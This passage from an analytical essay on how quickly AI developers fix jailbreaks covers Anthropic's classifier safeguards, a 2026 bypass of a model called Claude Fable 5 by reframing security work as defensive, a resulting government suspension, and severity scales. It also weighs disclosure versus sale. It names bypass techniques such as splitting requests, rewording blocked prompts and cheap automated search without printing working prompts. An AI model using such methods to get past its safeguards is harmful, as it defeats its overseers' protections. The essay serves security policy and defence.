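Whether ten days is fast enough depends on how someone would use the answers. Anthropic expects that a person trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. At three useful answers a day, ten days would allow 30, a substantial part of that help. But the company acknowledges that someone might quickly get a detailed plan and carry it out without further help, in which case even a fix within one day could be too late. *Rapid Response* draws the same distinction and recommends against relying only on quick patching where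 a single answer could do great harm.

The effort needed to find another jailbreak also matters. Anthropic invited the public to try to get past an earlier version of its classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than about 33.

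Suppose one such person works eight hours a day and starts looking for a new jailbreak as soon as Anthropic fixes the last one. Each search takes a little over six days. If Anthropic notices each new jailbreak at once and fixes it in one day, that person has a working jailbreak about 14% of the time. If the fix takes ten days, the share is about 62%. Both figures would be higher if several people searched independently and shared their results.

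This comparison is rough. The 50 hours may overstate how hard the released system is to attack, since Anthropic used smaller classifiers there and aimed for fewer false positives. On the other hand, the jailbreaks weren't fully reusable. Even people who had answered seven of the questions needed at least three more hours for the last one, and they could check how close they were with a grading system that someone actually seeking dangerous information wouldn't have.

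Anthropic also pays rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 (2025 terms) for reports of universal jailbreaks. It planned to run its monitoring on participants' accounts to see how often the monitoring detected successful attacks. The results could help estimate k, the chance that a single use exposes a jailbreak.

### When new training data aren't enough

Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because they learn from a written set of rules, or constitution, about which content to allow. A language model generates example conversations from the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those conversations. If a jailbreak exposes a gap in the examples, Anthropic can generate more and retrain the classifiers.

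Some weaknesses come from what the classifier can see, and more training on the same input can't fix them. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But it examined requests and answers separately, and it remained vulnerable to attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or disguised the answer. For example, an answer about harmless ingredients may look safe to a classifier that can't see the request, which gave those words another meaning.

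Anthropic therefore replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation. This more than halved successful attacks by human testers but required 50% more computing. To reduce that, the company added a first stage that screens all traffic with a probe, which uses little computing and checks the main model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. Suspicious conversations then go to a stronger combination of probe and classifier.

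| | First version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Additional computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

The refusal figure for the new version comes from a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

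The new design may also make some updates easier. The second stage checks flagged conversations before the system refuses anything, so Anthropic could make the first-stage probe more sensitive to a new jailbreak without immediately blocking more users, even if the probe wrongly flagged more harmless conversations. But a probe depends on the internal workings of a particular model, so the company would probably have to retrain it whenever it changed the main model.

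This kind of redesign is among the fixes for which Anthropic allows weeks to months. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the dates when the company discovered the two weaknesses and deployed the repair, so readers can't calculate how long this one took.

Other accounts of fixes also omit how long they took. In a post about its work with US and UK government testers, Anthropic says the testers used an automated system to turn a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, and that the company was using the result to improve its safeguards. Penligent's account of OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 gives the order of events but not the number of days between them.

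Developers that pay for jailbreak reports could fill much of this gap from their own records. Each report has a date, and the developer knows when it deployed the fix. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its reward programme would provide data to evaluate how quickly it patches jailbreaks. Publishing the median and longest delay between report and fix would show how often it patches within the 1–10 days, without revealing how the jailbreaks worked.

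## The bypass and repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The public timeline of Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 is more complete than that of most fixes, because the US government forced the company to withdraw the model and journalists covered the dispute almost hour by hour. Anthropic's own account omits the dates when Amazon found the bypass and when Anthropic heard of it, but press reports narrow each to within a few days.

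Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same model but has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers were meant to keep users from accessing the model's hacking skills. Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on this problem in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal and external testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

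| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| About 10 June | Pliny the Liberator claims a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| Probably 9–11 June | Amazon's researchers find a separate bypass |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US Treasury secretary about it |
| By 12 June | Anthropic has Amazon's report |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
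| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

### A public claim and a private report

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaks, announced on X soon after the launch that they had "liberated" Fable 5 with prompting methods that used several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with the model's supposed system prompt.

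Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, which is possible with nearly all language models, and had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. The company said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Fable 5 hands requests in sensitive areas to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which might explain the answers from another model.

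Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. A model's trained refusals are also safeguards, so someone who overcomes them has jailbroken the model in one sense, even without bypassing the classifiers. Anthropic uses the term only for bypasses that give real help with a high-risk activity. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a test of Pliny's examples, and the accounts of the suspension trace it to Amazon rather than to Pliny.

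Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest description of Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the security firm's founder, wrote it after reading the report at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as routine and defensive. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

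Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This wasn't public when the suspension began, and iClarified (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported at the time that there was no evidence that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to write working exploit code.

### When Amazon and Anthropic knew

Herrera and Nolan (2026) write in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the "newly released" model, and that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June. If the tests began after the release, Amazon found the bypass between 9 and 11 June. Amazon was among Glasswing's first partners, so it may have had the model before the public did and found the bypass earlier.

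Anthropic had the report by the evening of 12 June, when it described the contents in its statement. Three days later, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted the company. Based on these accounts, Anthropic learned of the bypass between 9 and 12 June. It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests, and Fortune (2026) could not establish whether the White House had asked for them.

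### From a phone call to a suspension

Jassy raised the bypass on a call with the White House scheduled for another subject. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

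The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. If that is right, Anthropic declined a chance to pause it voluntarily. People close to the company say it had no warning before a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, which gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and included no details of the threat.

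The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model without government approval. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut everyone out by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to say that the order meant taking the models offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

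Withdrawing Fable 5 ended the bypass for all users less than four days after the launch, but it also ended every legitimate use of the model. Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any developer.

### How dangerous was it?

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In the company's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

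Several outside experts agreed. iClarified reports that Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, said the flaws fell far short of what would normally cause alarm. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that other models could review code similarly and that Fable 5's protections were so strict that people in the field had joked about them on launch day. Luta Security concedes that the signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what other models could do than of what Amazon found.

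The comparison with weaker models is limited because Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Weaker models could find those too, so the results don't show what the same technique would have produced on code with flaws that only a model of Mythos's ability could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no Mythos-level ability, which is true of the report's examples, but it has not published a test on harder ones.

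The exploit demonstration fits poorly with Anthropic's further claim that everything the technique unlocked was routine defensive work. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of uses in which it classed developing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block, and repairing simple or known flaws as harmless.

The administration was concerned more with the model behind the safeguards than with the examples. An official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, it mattered little that weaker models could repeat Amazon's results, because a bypass of Fable 5 might enable much more. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that AISI uses to test hacking ability. A source familiar with the government's thinking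 accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated, and said there would have been no controls if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access.

That is a reasonable case for a short pause to find out how far a bypass reaches. It is harder to judge whether it justifies keeping the model offline longer, because the government has not published the tests that officials say it ran. Anthropic complained that by 12 June it had received only verbal evidence.

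The order probably had other causes besides the jailbreak. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm that they suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the underlying powers for publicly available AI systems.

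### Why the 18 days are not a patch lag

Senior engineers from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. Willison (2026) names three of the people due to meet the Commerce Department the next day, including the company's head of safeguards. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a method for judging future jailbreaks.

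According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic initially wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only refining its changes. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, thought the changes were insufficient, so Anthropic made more. The heads of various agencies then approved the revised changes one after another. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model.

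Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion differently, saying that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to block the one bypass the government wanted closed.

Some of the discussions had little to do with engineering. Willison quotes a passage in which one source suggested that, if no model could resist every jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling safe. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced steps that retraining a classifier doesn't require. It would give the government earlier access to new models, share information about significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

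| Interval | Length | What happened in it |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic learning of the bypass to the suspension | Less than 4 days | Assessment and argument with officials |
| From the directive to the end of the controls | 18 days | Retraining, government tests and negotiation |
| From Anthropic learning of the bypass to the return with a new classifier | 19–22 days | All of the above |
| From Anthropic learning of the bypass to a first working fix | Unknown | Probably mostly engineering |

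The 18 days run from a government order to a government decision, and neither date is when Anthropic learned of the bypass or finished a fix. The 19 to 22 days are closer to the definition of a patch lag, but they are a poor measure of Anthropic's speed because it couldn't deploy anything while it had to keep the model offline. If the suspension counts as blocking the jailbreak, the patch lag was under four days.

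The official's account implies that Anthropic had made some changes well before 30 June. The 19 to 22 days therefore do not show that it missed its target, the 1–10 days in which it says it can often adjust its classifiers. The date Anthropic finished the first version and the date the government's testers rejected it would show how much of the delay was technical.

### What the new classifier blocks, and at what cost

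Anthropic trained an improved classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the rest have too little detail to help an attacker. That figure covers the technique as Amazon described it, and Anthropic gives none for reworded versions. In 2023, rewording blocked prompts restored part of their success on GPT-3.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the repaired model in July, though Amazon's bypass was not a universal one.

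Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The technique appears to have been blocked, but she appears to have been right about the side effects. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already found the model too restrictive at its first release.

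Anthropic has not said how much the false positive rate rose. People who use the model all day would notice even a small increase. If the classifier wrongly flagged one extra coding request in 200, a programmer who sent 100 a day would get one extra false flag every two days on average.

A flagged user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8. This makes the block less disruptive, because the user can continue working with a weaker model. It also makes the security benefit harder to see, because Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests. The block mainly protects against the possibility that the technique would have worked on harder problems, where Fable 5 has an advantage.

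The dispute spread the technique much faster than users could have. Amazon's report was private, but Anthropic described the method in a sentence on 12 June, Moussouris published more detail, and by 15 June the wording was in a news headline. Worldwide coverage came less than a week after Amazon's finding, whereas prompts in 2023 took an average of 23 days to reach websites. The publicity did little immediate harm because nobody could try the technique on Fable 5 until the new classifier was in place, although anyone could still try it on other models.

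The number of people who used the bypass before the suspension is unknown. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks and could have searched the first days' records for similar requests, but its statements contain no count.

### A faster way to receive reports

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was forming a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of security flaws.

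Both measures could help Anthropic learn of a jailbreak sooner after its discovery, but they don't speed up retraining the classifier. The HackerOne programme could also supply the date that was missing in June, since submissions through a reporting platform normally carry a time stamp. Amazon, though, could already contact Anthropic directly and apparently did so promptly, but the two companies and the government did not agree on how serious the finding was.

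### Two scales for severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

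- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the known technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum rating, which an assessor may raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is a long expected patch lag, meaning the developer has no fix available soon.

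The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar framework in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. It groups these components into severity and likelihood, then adds the two scores to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other components can raise or lower the rating. The Forum asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

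The two schemes treat the spread and use of a jailbreak in much the same way.

| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to discover | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Needs costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure |
| Easy to discover | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Anyone can look it up and use it |
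| Hard to deploy | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | An expert has to steer the model |
| Easy to deploy | Works on the first or second try | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |

A jailbreak's rating can therefore rise as it spreads. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak might score 2 each for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment on the Forum's scale, and 0 for ease of discovery because its finder needed special equipment. If the total is the sum of the four components, it scores 6 out of 12. Once somebody posts the text where anyone can copy it, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9, although the jailbreak hasn't changed.

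A rating can also fall without a patch, because both schemes measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that helped a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have had a capability gain, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every security scanner detects the flaw.

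Amazon's bypass might score as follows on the Forum's scale, if one accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The scores of 1 and 2 are rough judgements.

| Component | As Amazon reported it | After the publicity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 0 | Weaker models found the same flaws |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | It worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task |
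| Ease of deployment | 1 | 1 | The request was simple, but the researchers did several later steps by hand |
| Ease of discovery | 2 | 3 | Others could have stumbled on it, and later the press described it |

With a capability gain of zero, the other scores hardly count, and the bypass would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. The Forum says developers should still handle such findings under their ordinary policies. An official who believed the technique could reach Mythos's full abilities would instead score capability gain at 2 or 3, and the bypass would rank much higher. A common scale would have helped the two sides see where they disagreed in June, but they would still have needed a test on harder code to settle the question.

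Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, so it ranks below the same technique on a public forum. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, because more people can use the public one, but a developer with a long queue might leave the private one unfixed until it leaks. The assessor's power to raise a score is presumably meant to prevent this.

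Neither scheme appears to set a deadline for a fix. The Forum's ratings are supposed to help organisations prioritise, according to Kumari in *Explained*, but neither that account nor Tom's Hardware mentions a number of days for any rating, and Anthropic's draft doesn't either. The closest thing to a deadline is Anthropic's promise, in its announcement of the model's return, to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it has confirmed a jailbreak's severity. This applies only to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. The promise doesn't limit how long confirmation can take or when the work must finish.

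## Publishing, withholding, reporting or selling a jailbreak

Developers have set themselves few deadlines for fixing jailbreaks, so much depends on whether the person who finds one shares it only within a small group, reports it to the developer, sells it or publishes it. That choice affects how many people have the jailbreak before the developer fixes it, and whether the developer hears of it at all.

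### Keeping it within a group

Some Discord users tried to keep their prompts off public platforms in 2023. Shen and colleagues read the comments on the "Anarchy" prompts and found people asking others not to repost them, to avoid detection. The earliest of these prompts in their data dates from 3 April 2023. The prompts reached websites 109 days later, around 21 July, and Reddit around 23 August.

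Prompts in general took an average of 23 days to reach websites, so the requests for secrecy may have worked for a while. But one group isn't enough to tell how much of the delay the requests caused. Discord servers admit people by invitation, which slows copying even when nobody asks for secrecy, and other groups that started on Discord also took longer to spread.

The secrecy probably didn't make the prompts work for longer, because the retests show no update that stopped the public prompts but missed the secret ones. OpenAI's 13 June version of GPT-3.5 came 71 days after the first "Anarchy" prompt, before that group of prompts had reached Reddit or the websites. It was almost as vulnerable to the large prompt groups as the March version, although most of those groups were already public. The November version stopped most of the prompts, but it came about 11 weeks after "Anarchy" reached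 Reddit.

Keeping a jailbreak secret should help more against a developer that watches forums for new ones, because the developer can find a secret jailbreak only by noticing its use. If every use is equally likely to expose the jailbreak, limiting it to a small group delays its discovery but doesn't change the expected number of uses before it is found.

Larger groups also find it harder to keep a jailbreak secret. If each member had a 1% chance per week of reposting a prompt, a group of ten would keep it private for about ten weeks on average, but a group of a hundred would have a 63% chance of leaking it in the first week.

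### Pliny's announcement of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator announced a technique that they said worked on all leading models, but withheld it for a disclosure period. In June, by contrast, they had posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5's answers soon after the model's launch. No developer or independent tester appears to have confirmed the July claim, and there appears to be no public record of a fix or a later release of the technique.

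*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in a test from the week of 13 July, combinations of publicly documented techniques produced no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A technique that worked on every leading model would probably have to be new, or adapt to each model's answers, which FAR.AI's fixed prompts didn't do. That is possible, since Xander Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested.

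People can also disagree about what counts as a working jailbreak. Anthropic rejected Pliny's claim about Fable 5 partly because the answers hadn't bypassed its classifiers, and the same disagreement could arise over the July technique. An independent tester could settle it by running the technique on each model with a fixed set of requests and publishing only the success rates.

### Where a finder can report

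Someone who finds a jailbreak and wants to report it may have nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete reporting routes. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws.

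Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, says that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI gives for problems with its models. He sent screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He had received only an automated reply when he published his account on 3 August 2026, at least nine months later.

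xAI may have fixed the jailbreak without replying to the report. But without a reply, the finder can't tell whether publishing the jailbreak would still be dangerous.

Google directs users to reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, tried them. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content, and the user gets no acknowledgement after using it. Another is a form for unlawful content, where Google warns that it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe the method used to get an answer.

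Google's explanation is that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The *Rapid Response* experiment supports their claim, since a retrained classifier stopped nearly all new attacks that used the six techniques it had learned. It doesn't show that a developer can fix the weakness permanently, and Google may mean a permanent fix. Still, a developer can block a technique while it works on the larger problem, but it needs someone to report the technique first.

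Well-connected testers get a better response from developers. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and countered the specific attacks that government testers reported before GPT-5.6 launched. Gleave has contacts at several developers and finds that they listen to FAR.AI. But the developers still dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act.

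### What the rewards programmes require

OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their submissions by criteria it doesn't publish. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal even resolved jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's agreement covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications.

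A company has a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it still works. After the fix, safety is a weaker reason for an NDA with no end date, although details of a fixed jailbreak can still help someone write a variant. The NDAs also make it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. They keep the dates of reports and fixes private too, which is one reason outsiders can't calculate these companies' patch lags.

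Some skilled people may avoid reward programs. When OpenAI announced rewards for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their submission. One said the subject interested them but that signing an NDA was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many capable researchers declined to join.

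Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser terms. Researchers don't sign an NDA, can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected developers, but the programme doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the model's suspension rather than to the severity of the risk.

They also suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from acknowledging reports, and cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that a written record of a model's risks could help people sue its developer. Nobody has shown that this fear explains any particular company's silence, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from a shortage of staff to answer reports. Ignoring reports isn't obviously safer for a company, because the finder still has a dated copy of the email.

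### Selling it

A Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim gave his jailbreaks away before he sold a product that used them. He posted a tutorial on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on research by the security company Cato Networks. By 21 June, 82 days later, he was advertising AI Pentest Checker to the same audience, a tool that scans websites for security flaws and uses jailbroken AI to analyse them.

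Trim's costs were apparently low. He said he had bought a key giving access to Claude from a Telegram reseller for $4. He combined two AI models with 14 conventional scanning tools and promised a finished report in under ten minutes. He offered the first 50 testers free access and named partners who would help him make money from the service. Cato regards the case as an early example of a wider trend, but how many paying customers he had, if any, is not public.

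The forum's members could already read the tutorial, so Trim was selling convenience more than secrecy. A paid service could make a jailbreak last longer in practice, because the seller has a reason to replace whatever a developer blocks, whereas a free post stays as written. Trim claimed that one of his prompts drew on a leaked system prompt from Fable 5. If the leak came after that model's release on 9 June, he used it within 12 days.

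Security firms learn mainly about sellers who advertise. They would have little chance of discovering someone who found a jailbreak and quietly sold it to one buyer, so Trim may be a poor guide to how the more valuable jailbreaks are sold.

People who find a jailbreak can also sell it to defenders. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market instead. Its own rewards far exceed the price of the cheap prompts ZeroFox found for sale, but those prompts are probably not comparable to a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. Nobody appears to have published reliable prices for that kind of jailbreak.

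Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays researchers for jailbreaks. 0DIN reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Fable 5 was suspended before 0DIN finished testing it, so 11 is a minimum. The counts suggest that many jailbreaks kept working after one change of model, but they can't show whether the others failed because someone had reported them or because Anthropic had improved its safeguards generally.

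0DIN also has a scanning tool to promote. Its account of the suspension is doubtful because it blames Pliny's public jailbreak, whereas Anthropic traces the government's order to Amazon's private report.

### Giving other developers notice

Researchers who plan to publish often tell the affected developers first, but many don't say how far in advance. Shen and colleagues notified OpenAI, ZhipuAI, Databricks and LMSYS, whose models they had tested. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS had acknowledged the message. The paper doesn't state how much notice they gave, though this mattered less than usual because the prompts were already online.

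*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and print text it had memorised in training, including some personal information. The team, from Google DeepMind and several universities, reported that it told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The attack is closely related to a jailbreak, but it extracts training data instead of an answer to a forbidden question.

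Ninety days is a common notice period for software flaws. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers in 1–10 days, so 90 days may be longer than necessary for a simple jailbreak. It may be too short for other problems. The team pointed out that OpenAI could block the particular prompt without removing the underlying weakness, because the model would still have memorised the text.

Anthropic also briefed other developers before it published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, an April 2024 paper on a technique that exploits very long prompts. It didn't say publicly how much notice it gave them. One of its arguments for publishing was that the technique was simple enough for others to find on their own before long.

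### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

Research on software suggests that public disclosure speeds up fixes. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on any given day. If that daily chance were constant over time, disclosure would cut a median wait of 50 days to about 20.

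Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others. However, disclosure wasn't random. Someone might publish a flaw because a patch was nearly ready, which would make publication look more effective than it was. A second dataset gave consistent results, but both datasets could have the same bias.

The result may not carry over to jailbreaks, because a software patch removes a defined fault and its release is a clear event. A developer can announce a fix for a jailbreak after blocking only one wording, while variants keep working. For example, after OpenAI blocked most of the tested prompts in November 2023, light rewording restored a good part of their success. Publicity might therefore speed up the announcement of a fix more than it speeds up the end of the technique.

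The closest evidence on jailbreaks comes from FAR.AI's tests. Hundreds of universal combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They came almost entirely from public techniques that, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, other leading developers already defended against. Publication wasn't enough to make xAI and Google block them. It may have helped Anthropic and OpenAI, but a test on a single date can't separate the effect of publication from the effects of their own research and private reports.

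### Attacks before and after disclosure

Disclosure also informs attackers. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known software flaws. By checking when each file first appeared, they identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by factors of between 2 and 100,000.

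These figures support arguments for both publishing and withholding. Attackers can exploit a secret flaw for most of a year, so withholding the details doesn't protect everyone. But an attack that only a few people know about may become common once its details are public.

Part of the later surge probably comes from users who are slow to install patches. A developer that hosts its own model doesn't have to wait for users to install a fix, so publishing after an effective fix should cause a much smaller surge. Publishing before a fix could be worse than in software, since copying a prompt takes less skill than writing a malicious program.

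The two studies allow a rough calculation. Suppose a developer takes 25 days to fix a jailbreak after a private report and ten after publication, consistent with the hazard ratio of 2.5. If attackers use the jailbreak 100 times a day while it is private, they use it 2,500 times before the fix. Publication reduces that total only if daily use afterwards stays below 250. At 5,000 uses a day after publication, the total would be 50,000.

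Immediate publication reduces total use only if it speeds up the repair by a larger factor than it increases daily use. Most of the increases that Bilge and Dumitraş found were far above two and a half, although the smallest was below it. By this calculation, private reporting is better if the developer responds to it. If the developer never responds, private use continues indefinitely, and ending it may justify even a large increase in use after publication.

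Total use is a crude measure of harm here too. A few hundred uses by people planning an attack could do more harm than thousands by curious people. Publication might attract mainly curious people, in which case the calculation overstates the harm it does.

### How long would a secret last?

Withholding a jailbreak helps only if other people don't find it. Ablon's RAND analysis found that secret software exploits last 6.9 years on average, which suggests that rediscovery can be slow. RAND separately estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws in a year. This rate is lower than the 6.9-year average would suggest because the two estimates use different methods.

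Jailbreaks probably don't stay exclusive for nearly as long on weakly protected models. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58 each, so keeping one secret does little to stop an attacker who can pay to find another. Secrecy could matter a great deal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where the same search would cost more than $14,000 if it succeeded at all.

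Developers also replace their models every few months, and a new model may resist an old jailbreak even if nobody has reported it. Software can stay in use for many years with the same flaw. RAND's lifetimes are therefore probably too long for jailbreaks of a particular model, but a technique can outlast many models.

### Arguments for releasing at once and for waiting

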